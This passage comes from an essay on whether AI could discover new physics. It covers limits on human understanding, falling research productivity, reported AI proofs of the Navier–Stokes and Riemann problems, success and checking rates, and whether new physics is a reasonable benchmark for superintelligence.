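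Deutsch's argument is therefore most useful against the claim that some physics is beyond any human mind. It doesn't rule out physics that would take a person 10,000 years to discover. A machine that could do that work in a year would have no kind of intelligence that people lack, but in practice only the machine would make the discovery.

### Ideas that no human could have

The philosopher Colin McGinn proposed in 1989 that some truths are permanently out of our reach. He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. McGinn was writing about how the brain produces consciousness, not about physics. He thought consciousness had a natural explanation, but that human minds had the wrong structure to find it. In his view, people understand things by breaking them into simple parts and finding the laws for how those parts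 combine, and consciousness does not fit this pattern.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, object that McGinn treats two different limits as one. People might be unable to form an accurate theory of something, or they might have the theory and be unable to picture what it describes. For example, people can count the edges of a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, even though nobody can picture one. Sliding a cube in a fourth direction forms a tesseract, which has the cube's 12 edges at the start, another 12 at the end, and one traced by each of the cube's 8 corners, for a total of 32.

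Physicists calculate very accurately with curved spacetime and quantum particles, though they cannot picture either the way they picture a falling apple. So feeling baffled, which McGinn offers as evidence about consciousness, is weak evidence that a theory is out of reach. Boudry and colleagues add that scientists also rely on mathematics, instruments, computers and each other. Probably no single person understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson.

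They conclude that anyone who calls a problem permanently unsolvable should show that no combination of such aids would help. That is asking too much, because nobody could check every combination, and the lack of a proof that a limit exists does not show that there is none. But their distinction narrows the question for physics. Being unable to picture a theory is no obstacle, as long as someone can write it down and test its predictions.

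The laws of physics may be short. Yudkowsky guesses that they take about 500 bits, which would fit into 63 characters of computer text. A short law can still be very hard to find, and understanding it may require concepts that take years to learn, as general relativity does. But if the laws are anywhere near that short, people will probably have more trouble finding them than holding them in mind.

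A machine could have blind spots too. According to Boudry and colleagues, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that any finite thinking system has a built-in structure that limits which thoughts it can have. A superintelligence with a very different structure might find ideas that people could never have and miss some that people find easy. Physicists would then do best to use both human and machine thinking.

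### Are discoveries getting harder?

Boudry and colleagues think human science is more likely to slow down gradually than to hit a wall. Max Planck expected something similar, and wrote that each advance makes the next one more difficult. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tried to measure this. They divided the rate of progress by the effort that went into it:

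research productivity = growth rate / number of researchers

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, the paper found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving every 13 years on average.

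Critics dispute what these figures measure. A steady growth rate requires ever larger gains. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip added a few thousand in 1971 and adds billions today. Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that economy-wide productivity tends to rise by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. On that view, a falling growth rate does not mean that ideas are adding less. But most of the 41-fold drop comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort, so output per researcher would still have fallen a lot even if yearly gains had stayed the same size. Alexey Guzey and co-authors objected that economic productivity depends on much besides new ideas, such as how well companies use old ones.

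None of this measures physics directly. In *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018), Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen came closer by asking 93 physicists to compare pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries. The physicists rated discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s most highly. Ratings then fell, with a partial recovery in the 1960s, even though the number of physicists had grown enormously. The ratings may favor older discoveries, whose importance has had longer to become clear and which physicists learn to admire as students.

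A researcher who commented on *Superintelligence 5* described the same trend in the small field of graphene research. Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The experiment that led to a Nobel Prize involved making some graphene, attaching a few wires and measuring how it conducted at low temperature. A few years later, a publishable experiment might require putting another material between two sheets of graphene, placing wires very precisely and removing the surface on which the stack had been built. The researcher had done one of the simple experiments himself but could not do another that simple.

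If physics gets harder at the rate Bloom and colleagues found, the 1,000 copies would lose much of their advantage. Assume that a field has 5,000 researchers, so that the copies supply ten times its present effort, and ignore the delays in the earlier example. Assume also that the difficulty depends on how much people have already discovered. Then after t years the copies have made

13 × log₂(1 + 0.53t)

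years' worth of progress at today's rate. In ten years that comes to about 35 years of progress instead of 100. The original 5,000 researchers would have managed eight. Ten times the effort therefore gives a little over four times the progress.

Physics can become harder without requiring a new kind of mind. Graphene experiments, for example, became harder but remained comprehensible. Rising difficulty is a reason to want more and faster minds, but it would be a reason to want a different kind only if some discoveries could not be broken into steps that a human-level mind can take.

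### Why fundamental theory stalled

The strongest reason to suspect a limit on human understanding is that no new fundamental theory has passed an experimental test since physicists completed the Standard Model in the 1970s. In *Has human evolution reached its peak for cognitive understanding?*, Boudry introduces the question of human limits with physicists' failure to unify general relativity and quantum mechanics.

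A lack of data could explain the failure, without any limit on human thought. The founders of quantum mechanics had decades of unexplained measurements of light from atoms. Today's theorists have only a few clues and far more proposals than they can test. They seem to lack evidence more than ideas, although it may be that nobody has thought of the right idea yet.

Others blame the way physicists work. Deutsch told Patel that theoretical physics had become rigid in the 1920s and had still not fully recovered. Otherwise, he thought, physicists would have invented quantum computers in the 1930s and built them in the 1960s. In *The Trouble with Physics* (2006), the physicist Lee Smolin argued that string theory dominated hiring in the United States, making it risky for young theorists to work on anything else. The 29 years before Bell's theorem support this kind of explanation, because many physicists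 in that period treated questions about the meaning of quantum mechanics as settled or as mere philosophy.

How much AI would help depends on which explanation is right. If physicists lack data, 1,000 fast copies of an AI will produce more proposals and then wait for data too. If the problem is the culture of the field, copies that don't need jobs could quickly explore ideas that people have neglected. But developers train AI on what physicists have written, so the copies may also learn to ignore the same ideas.

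If the human mind cannot grasp the next theory, copies of a human-level AI will fail to find it even when good data arrive. Such a limit would be hard to distinguish from ordinary difficulty, but a long failure by both people and machines to explain clear, detailed evidence would be some sign of it. Fundamental physics currently has little evidence of that kind, so we can infer very little about the limits of the human mind from its stall.

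### Breadth without a breakthrough

Chandra and colleagues concluded from their tests that, by October 2026, the leading AI agents had greater breadth than any individual physicist. They also wrote that autonomous agents had not yet achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, and that nobody could simply give an agent a major problem and expect a solution. The quantum gravity proposal of November 2026 has not changed this, because experts dispute it and a physicist chose its question and assumptions.

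Knowledge of more than one field has led to important ideas in physics before. In 1963 Philip Anderson, who studied solids, suggested that the mathematics of superconductors could explain how force-carrying particles acquire mass. The next year Peter Higgs and others worked out a version that agreed with special relativity, and it became part of the Standard Model. An AI system that knows both solid-state and particle physics thoroughly should be good at noticing such connections. If the next theory only required combining two known ideas, it would be somewhat surprising that AI agents have not found it yet.

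AI agents have had little time, however. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026, and Chandra and colleagues gave agents less than a day for each attempt. Einstein spent eight years on general relativity, and even at 50 times human speed that work would take about two months. Physicists also mostly ask agents to calculate and search the literature, which rarely requires a new concept.

Agents have done better in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues say they have used them to solve important open problems, including one about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. In some cases, the people who prompted the agents had no formal training in mathematics. This shows that agents can solve problems that had stumped human experts. But the prize problem was stated precisely, and mathematicians can check a proof without an experiment.

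Jedlička (2026) argues in *Quo Vadis?* that, with AI, people no longer necessarily supply the main creative contribution in science, and that their role can shrink largely to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. That may describe the mathematics well, but in fundamental physics, setting the objective can be most of the work.

Today's AI agents may therefore lack an ability that some humans already have. The agents know more physics than Einstein did and calculate far faster, but nobody has shown that they can pick out a neglected question and work on it for years. If this is the ability they lack, 1,000 faster copies of them would mostly produce more calculations. An AI that could choose questions as well as the best physicists might find new theories without thinking in ways that humans can't.

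## What separates reliable discovery from an occasional breakthrough?

An AI system that makes thousands of attempts can produce a breakthrough even if nearly all of them fail. A breakthrough is a single result of high importance, however many failures lie behind it. Reliable discovery means producing correct and significant results at a known, repeatable rate per attempt. To judge how reliable a system is, we need four figures:

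- the share of its attempts that succeed
- the share of its claims that are right
- the cost of each correct result, including failed attempts and checking
- the importance of the correct results

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that he marks a problem as open when he personally doesn't know a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers. The literature search was useful, but none of the ten answers was new.

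### One success in 500 attempts

Suppose that each attempt at an open problem has a 1 percent chance of success, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that 500 attempts all fail is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

so the chance of at least one success is about 99.3 percent. On average, five attempts would succeed and 495 would fail. A company that published only the five successes would look as impressive as one whose system had solved five problems out of five. But a physicist who needed the answer to one particular question would find the first system nearly useless for a single attempt.

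The attempts would be less likely to produce even one success if they shared a weakness, as attempts by copies of one model may. Someone also has to recognise the successes, which is often the hard part in physics.

### When most candidates are wrong

Imagine that an AI proposes 1,000 theories, of which 10 are right. Expert reviewers pass 95 percent of the right theories and only 5 percent of the wrong ones. The share of right theories among those that pass is

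(10 × 0.95) / (10 × 0.95 + 990 × 0.05) = 9.5 / 59 ≈ 16%

These reviewers make a mistake only one time in 20, yet about five out of six of the theories they pass are wrong. If half of the 1,000 theories were right, 95 percent of those the same reviewers passed would be right. Journal referees mostly judge papers whose authors have already thrown away many bad ideas, so a journal's experience with human authors may be a poor guide to how well it would handle a machine's unfiltered output.

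A second group of reviewers could help. If they were as accurate as the first group and made independent mistakes, about 78 percent of the theories that passed both rounds would be right. If they made the same mistakes, the share would stay close to 16 percent. Shared mistakes are a particular risk when copies of one AI model review each other's work. For 90 percent of passing theories to be right after a single round, reviewers could pass only about one in every 1,000 wrong theories.

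Human theorists have had similar trouble. In December 2015, both large LHC experiments reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected with a combined energy of around 750 GeV, which might have come from a new particle. Theorists proposed explanations in about 500 papers. By August 2016, the experiments had collected more data and the excess had disappeared. Many of the calculations were probably correct, but there was no new particle to explain.

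### Why mathematics moved first

When a mathematical proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, software can check it with almost no chance of accepting a wrong proof. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step against basic rules of logic. For example, Lean's standard library defines an even number as one that equals k + k for some whole number k. To prove that the sum of two even numbers, k + k and m + m, is even, the author offers k + m as the whole number the definition requires. The kernel accepts the proof only if the rules of arithmetic turn (k + k) + (m + m) into (k + m) + (k + m).

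Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. With such a checker, a system can make 500 attempts and keep whatever passes, so the failures cost money but do not mislead anyone.

A proof checker such as Lean cannot confirm a physical theory. It could in principle check that the theory's predictions follow from its assumptions, although physicists often use methods that nobody has made rigorous enough to formalise. Only observation can test whether the assumptions hold in nature. A formal proof based on Newton's law of gravity would pass even though Mercury's orbit contradicts the law.

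### The Navier–Stokes proof

The difference between a theorem and a fact about nature matters for OpenAI's best-known result. On September 8, 2026, the company announced a solution to another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid such as water:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure divided by its density, ν measures its viscosity, and f is any outside force. The second equation means the fluid does not compress. Viscosity smooths the motion, while the term (u·∇)u can concentrate it. The question is whether a smooth flow can ever break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time.

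OpenAI's system found that the Navier-Stokes equations allow a fluid's speed to become infinite. In its solution, a vortex tightens and spins ever faster while the total energy stays finite, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, as the official statement of the problem permits. This is a new result in a known theory, since the equations date from the 19th century. A real fluid consists of molecules, however, and the equations would stop describing it before its speed became infinite.

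About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, a specialist on the problem, told Mint that the 166-page paper was "a bit of a Frankenstein". The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). But in October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

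People had a large part in choosing the target. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that it launched the effort on September 1 after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. The rumours seem to have come from work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had spent almost a year on related fluid problems with help from Claude and OpenAI's coding agent. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their drafts and says he got no answer. Infobae reported that OpenAI denied using their data or ideas. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result of their own.

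The same effort covered all six open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens, about 130 billion of them for Navier–Stokes. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives a reported cost of $15 million. If that covers only the Navier–Stokes work, the whole effort would have cost about $35 million at the same price per token. A fair estimate of the discovery's cost should include some of the money spent on problems the agents failed to solve.

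### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next release came closer to showing a success rate. On October 6, the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

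Dividing 372 groups by 4,000 problems gives about 9 percent, and dividing 722 manuscripts by 4,000 gives about 18 percent. Neither is a true success rate, because one group may answer several problems, OpenAI may have left out correct but minor answers, and some published proofs may be wrong. Still, these figures suggest that the model failed on most problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so even with a 9 percent success rate, the model would cost far less than years of a mathematician's time.

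About 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the others contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts, about 2 percent of the total, are a poor guide to the error rate because outside mathematicians could not have read most of the manuscripts carefully by then.

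Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, people did little steering, though OpenAI still selected what to publish. It did not release the prompts, so outsiders cannot check how much help the prompts contained.

The model may have chosen some of the questions itself. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI has begun to choose research questions, which physicists have found it does poorly. This would be a limited achievement, since an obscure question that nobody has asked may not be worth answering.

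### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers s. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only where the real part of s is ½. This limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, a standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below one million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis holds, the estimate cannot be off by more than about 550 at that point, and similar limits apply further along the number line.

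Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code and no ordinary written proof. Within a day, volunteers had checked four things, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.
- The code runs without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
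- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- Every step is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The communities declared "full confidence" in the result. The result also implies one of OpenAI's claims from October, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This confirms the claim but does not show that OpenAI's proof was sound.

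Nobody yet understands the whole argument. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that Alpöge has a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, which he considers unreadable, and that he acknowledged in a footnote that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One of Stepanov's techniques comes from calculus and fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a series of mathematical transformations, and by his account Claude determined how many the proof needed. He was therefore steering the work for much of the roughly six weeks it took, although he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

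Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and they are still working through it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Software checked a far longer proof in a day because Alpöge and Claude had put it into Lean.

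The Clay Institute has stricter conditions for its prize. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Neither the Navier–Stokes proof nor the Riemann proof can have met these conditions yet.

### Counting the failures

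These two proofs are impressive, but they are little evidence of how often AI would solve a problem of similar difficulty. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, raised this issue in August 2026, when OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra. He wrote in *Two critical updates re* that the company had provided "a numerator without a denominator", because it had not disclosed which problems the model failed to solve.

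OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* stated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. The software developer Simon Willison read this as the cost per problem and noted, in a 2026 piece with the same title, that OpenAI had not reported how many times it had spent that much without finding a solution. If the model solved one problem in ten at $2,000 per attempt, each solution would cost $20,000. Even that would be cheap for a problem on which mathematicians had made no progress for a decade.

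Marcus also suspected that OpenAI's real advance was finding out which problems its methods could solve. Alpöge had reproduced about half of the ten results within 24 hours using Fable, an Anthropic model already on sale. This gives some support to Marcus's suspicion, but Alpöge had the advantage of knowing that an AI could solve each problem. The October release partly addressed the complaint by stating how many problems had been attempted. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failed problems too, so that others can see which kinds are hard for the model.

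A few tests do record every problem tried. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a February 2026 test of an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors had solved them but not published the solutions. OpenAI later said that at least five of the model's proofs were probably correct. It had also expected a sixth to be correct, but experts found that it was wrong. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, set AI systems the harder task of solving 68 previously unsolved Erdős problems in its FrontierMath benchmark.

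Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research without a fixed answer in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

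| Test | Tried | Succeeded | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof (OpenAI's model) | 10 | At least 5, by OpenAI's count | Experts had solved it privately |
| Epoch's Erdős set, fixed budget | 68 | 2 | Unsolved but precisely stated |
| Epoch's Erdős set, all attempts | 68 | Reportedly 5 | Unsolved but precisely stated |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 2 | 0 | Open-ended research |

The tests used different models, so the table cannot show exactly how much each kind of difficulty matters. The samples are also small. Two successes in 68 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4 to 10 percent, and a system that succeeds half the time would fail both of two attempts a quarter of the time. But the success rates are far below the 98 percent that Astra reached on TheoPhysEval, where every problem had a known answer and a standard way to reach it.

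### How often people succeed

Human breakthroughs are rare and hard to predict too. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Roberta Sinatra and colleagues studied the careers of 2,887 physicists and found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. These papers tend to come in the first couple of decades of a career, but mainly because physicists publish more in those years.

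Sinatra and colleagues explain a paper's impact as the product of luck and a quality of the scientist that hardly changes over a career. Some physicists therefore do better than others throughout their careers, even though nobody can predict which of their papers will matter most.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed the equal-odds rule, which says that the number of important works a scientist produces is, on average, proportional to the total number. If 2 percent of papers are important, someone who writes 50 can expect one important paper, and someone who writes 200 can expect four. If the rule also held for AI, running more copies would produce more breakthroughs without making any one attempt more likely to succeed. Nobody has shown that the rule holds for AI. Citations are also only a rough measure of importance.

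These studies count published papers, so they leave out the ideas that scientists tried and abandoned. Marcus's complaint therefore also applies to people. Nobody knows how many bad ideas Einstein had for each good one. AI developers could count the failed ideas, because software can record every attempt.

Such records could soon give a useful success rate for new results in known theories. A rate for new fundamental theories would be much harder to establish. Physicists have accepted only a few such theories since 1900, and testing another could take decades. Even if an AI found one, we would need several more successes, and a count of the failures, to know whether it could do so reliably.

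### The cost of checking

If people check every attempt, a correct result costs

(cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) / share of attempts that are right

Making AI cheaper helps much less than improving its proposals or checking them faster. Suppose each attempt costs $3, a physicist's week of checking it costs $2,000, and 1 percent of attempts are right. Each correct result then costs about $200,000. Making the attempts free would save only $300 per correct result, while doubling the share that are right or halving the cost of checking would save about $100,000.

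Checking a draft may take longer than a week. Sky News Arabia reported that people took weeks to check a high-energy physics draft that ChatGPT and Claude wrote together in hours. If an AI takes five hours to write a draft and a physicist takes three weeks to check it, the AI can write about 1,750 drafts in a year and the physicist can check 17, so someone has to choose those 17 without having checked the others.

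High-energy theorists already face a milder version of this problem, with about 30 percent more papers in 2026 than in 2025. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who runs hundreds of agents, told Understanding AI that many of the new papers are badly written but that the science is "probably pretty solid". Nobody has time to read them all to check. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, compared the situation to an endless buffet, because even excellent papers are no use to researchers who can't absorb any more.

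AI can do some of the checking. Astra has found mistakes in experts' solutions, and a model from a different company might catch errors the first model missed. Physicists could also ask agents to write more of their derivations in Lean, but that would shift some of the work to people like Hansen, who have to check that the formal version matches what the paper claims.

Scientists can also raise their success rate by choosing easier problems. An analysis of 41.3 million natural science papers, described in Mint, found that scientists who use AI publish more and are cited more, but that AI use shrank the range of topics by almost 5 percent. In a Google survey of more than 600 scientists, almost half said that AI pushes them towards safer projects, and only 28 percent thought it was enabling more speculative work. A field could therefore produce correct results more reliably while becoming less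 likely to find a new fundamental theory.

Aron Wall, a physicist at Syracuse University who consults for Anthropic, expects the growing number of AI papers to make personal recommendations more important. He already finds most papers because somebody tells him about them. That saves time, but it favours authors with good connections. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, said he would probably have deleted some of OpenAI's October manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. An important result in a badly written AI paper could easily go unread.

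## Is new physics a reasonable benchmark for superhuman science?

Sam Altman has proposed new physics as a test of AI, but without the fixed task and scoring rule that a benchmark needs. When Cambridge students asked him in 2023 whether larger language models would lead to AGI, he said that another breakthrough would probably be necessary. According to The Decoder, he then switched to a stricter term, saying that if a superintelligence "can't discover novel physics, I don't think it's a superintelligence". By this standard, every superintelligence must be able to discover new physics, though other systems might be able to as well.

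On September 24, 2025, Altman put a different test to the physicist David Deutsch. He asked whether a future model, GPT-8, would be AGI if it had "figured out quantum gravity" and could describe how it did so and "why it decided to work on that" (Windows Central, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it…*). "I think it would, yes," Deutsch replied (SlashGear, *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*). Passing this test would be enough to show general intelligence of the kind people have, but no more than that. Neither statement implies that a machine that discovers new physics is superintelligent.

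Deutsch's agreement is a little surprising, because he denies that anyone can test for AGI the way engineers test software. According to The Decoder, he argues that we know people are general intelligences by their stories, and that thinking is mainly a matter of choosing one's motivations. GPT-8's explanation of why it chose the problem therefore probably matters more to him than its solution. But language models are trained on many scientists' memoirs, and a model could easily write a convincing account of motives it never had. Einstein's account of how he found general relativity was also misleading. Developers could at least compare an AI agent's account with a log of what it did.

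### Necessary and sufficient

A superintelligence could fail Altman's first test because the evidence it needs does not exist. In 1850, a superintelligence could perhaps have found the laws of electromagnetism years before James Clerk Maxwell did, since physicists had already done most of the relevant experiments. But it could not have established that a strong force holds atomic nuclei together, because nobody had yet observed a nucleus. If the next fundamental theory differs from the accepted ones only at energies far beyond the reach of any collider, a superintelligence today would be in the same position. It might also write down the right theory in 2030 but not pass the test until an experiment confirmed the theory in 2070, even if the system itself had not changed in those 40 years.

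Discovering new physics isn't sufficient proof of superintelligence either. The neural networks that helped the Emory group find a new law in dusty plasma can do nothing else, and nobody would call them superintelligent. Windows Central raises a similar objection to Altman's second test, that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering other subjects. This matters less for a general-purpose model, because other tests can measure its other skills. Luck is a bigger problem. If many companies' models each proposed a different theory of quantum gravity, experiments might eventually favour one of them, and the company behind it would look brilliant even if its model had no better reasons than the others.

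It would also be hard to tell how much of a discovery to credit to the AI. The theoretical physicist who wrote for Science 2.0 in November 2026 has helped train AI models. If a company announced that its model's theory explained a known observation, he would want to know whether the observation was in the training data, whether developers had used it to improve the model, and how many theories they had tried before publishing one that matched.

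### What the test does well

Zhang (2026) argues in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* that a high score on standard physics problems is not enough to tell whether a model understands physics or has seen similar problems before. New physics avoids this problem because a law that nobody knows cannot have been leaked or memorised.

Nature also provides an independent test, because how it behaves doesn't depend on any company's interests. Experimenters can still make mistakes. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, mainly because of a badly connected cable. But other groups can repeat a measurement, and those that repeated this one found a normal speed.

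A third advantage is that the best humans have set a standard. Physicists largely agree that general relativity and quantum mechanics were great achievements, so they can compare a machine's work with these theories.

That standard is too high for the test to measure progress well. Almost no physicist has found a fundamental theory, and no new one has passed an experimental test since the 1970s. An AI as good as a typical professor would score zero, the same as a program that can't do physics at all. But lowering the standard encourages companies to use the word "new" too loosely, as OpenAI did when it described a theory with no Higgs field as a completion of the Standard Model.

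### Three pass marks

How useful the benchmark is depends on which kind of new physics counts.

| Pass mark | Must a superintelligence pass? | Would passing show superintelligence? | Met by late November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New result in a known theory | Almost certainly | No, physicists do it all the time | Yes |
| New law found in data | Only if it has suitable data or a laboratory | No, a narrow program can help to find one | Only with people directing the work |
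| New fundamental theory | Not if the evidence is out of reach | It would be strong evidence, but not of breadth | No |

AI agents meet the lowest standard without help if someone gives them the question. Chandra and colleagues describe every answer in TheoPhysEval as technically new and some as publishable, but none as pathbreaking. Models reached a more important result, the gluon formula, with more human help.

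Agents do much worse when they have to carry out a whole project. For *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks. The original projects took more than 8,000 hours in total, or roughly 140 each. An agent receives the sort of brief a supervisor gives at the start of a project, with no method specified. It has to review the literature, plan and carry out the work, and submit both numerical results and a paper.

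A program checks the numbers, and an AI reviewer checks that the work meets conditions the physicist considers essential. If it fails any of these checks, it scores zero. Otherwise its score is

100 × Σ wᵢsᵢ / (2 Σ wᵢ)

where sᵢ is a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for each further aspect of quality, such as how well the paper motivates the work, and wᵢ is the weight of that aspect. A beautifully written paper with a wrong result therefore gets nothing.

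You et al. tested 22 models, some at more than one setting, and gave each three attempts at every task. None succeeded in more than 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27 percent. The models included GPT-6 Astra, which had solved 98 percent of TheoPhysEval. Physicists who read Astra's attempts found that loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition hurt its performance more than gaps in knowledge or mistakes in execution. The scores may be slightly too low if some models were marked wrong for valid approaches that the task's author had not foreseen, although other specialists reviewed the tasks to prevent this. The scores may also be too high, because 18 of the tasks come from published research that the models could have read.

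The Emory result meets the standard of finding a new law in data, but only with people directing the work. No AI has met the highest standard. The one serious candidate, Chandrasekaran's work on quantum gravity, makes no measurable predictions yet, so experimenters cannot test it.

### If nobody understands the answer

Mathematicians have accepted a proof of the four colour theorem that relies on a computer check too long to do by hand, and an AI could similarly give physicists a theory that nobody fully understands. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment. They argue that it would transform science, but that scientists would still want to know how it made its predictions.

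Krenn and colleagues borrow a definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. The oracle could give the exact pressure without giving anyone this insight. Krenn and colleagues put AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, in the same class as the oracle.

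They propose two conditions, either of which would show that a machine has gained scientific understanding:

- It can recognise the consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context.
- It can transfer its understanding to a human expert.

They suggest checking the second by having a machine teach a theory to a human student. A referee then questions the machine and the student separately. If the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better across a range of situations, the machine has understood the theory.

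The first condition is hard to apply, because a neural network computes whenever it produces anything. A machine could fail the teaching test because of its student's limits, although Krenn and colleagues believe that a machine that truly understands something can always explain it, even if the subject is far beyond what experts know. A machine could also pass by teaching a false theory, since Krenn and colleagues set aside whether the explanation is true. Physicists would therefore still need an experiment to test the theory.

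Current AI systems seem to be better at prediction than at explanation. *EurekaBench* (2026) tests agents on finding mechanisms behind observations in six fields, including plasma physics and astrophysics. The agents predicted more accurately than human scientists but fell well short of them in scientific insight. In *DiscoverPhysics*, which tests agents in simulated worlds with strange laws, GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave the best explanations. GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a formula early and keep adjusting its numbers.

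Physics has had theories in this halfway state before. Before 1905, Hendrik Lorentz had the equations that relate measurements by moving observers. Einstein derived them that year from the principle that light has the same speed for everyone, but Lorentz's equations were already a discovery. If an AI's predictions kept coming true, it would be odd to deny that it had discovered something, even if nobody could follow its reasoning. Such a discovery would satisfy the wording of Altman's 2023 test but not his 2025 test, which requires the model to tell its story. Physicists would also struggle to work out where the theory might stop being accurate.

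### Prizes and rediscoveries

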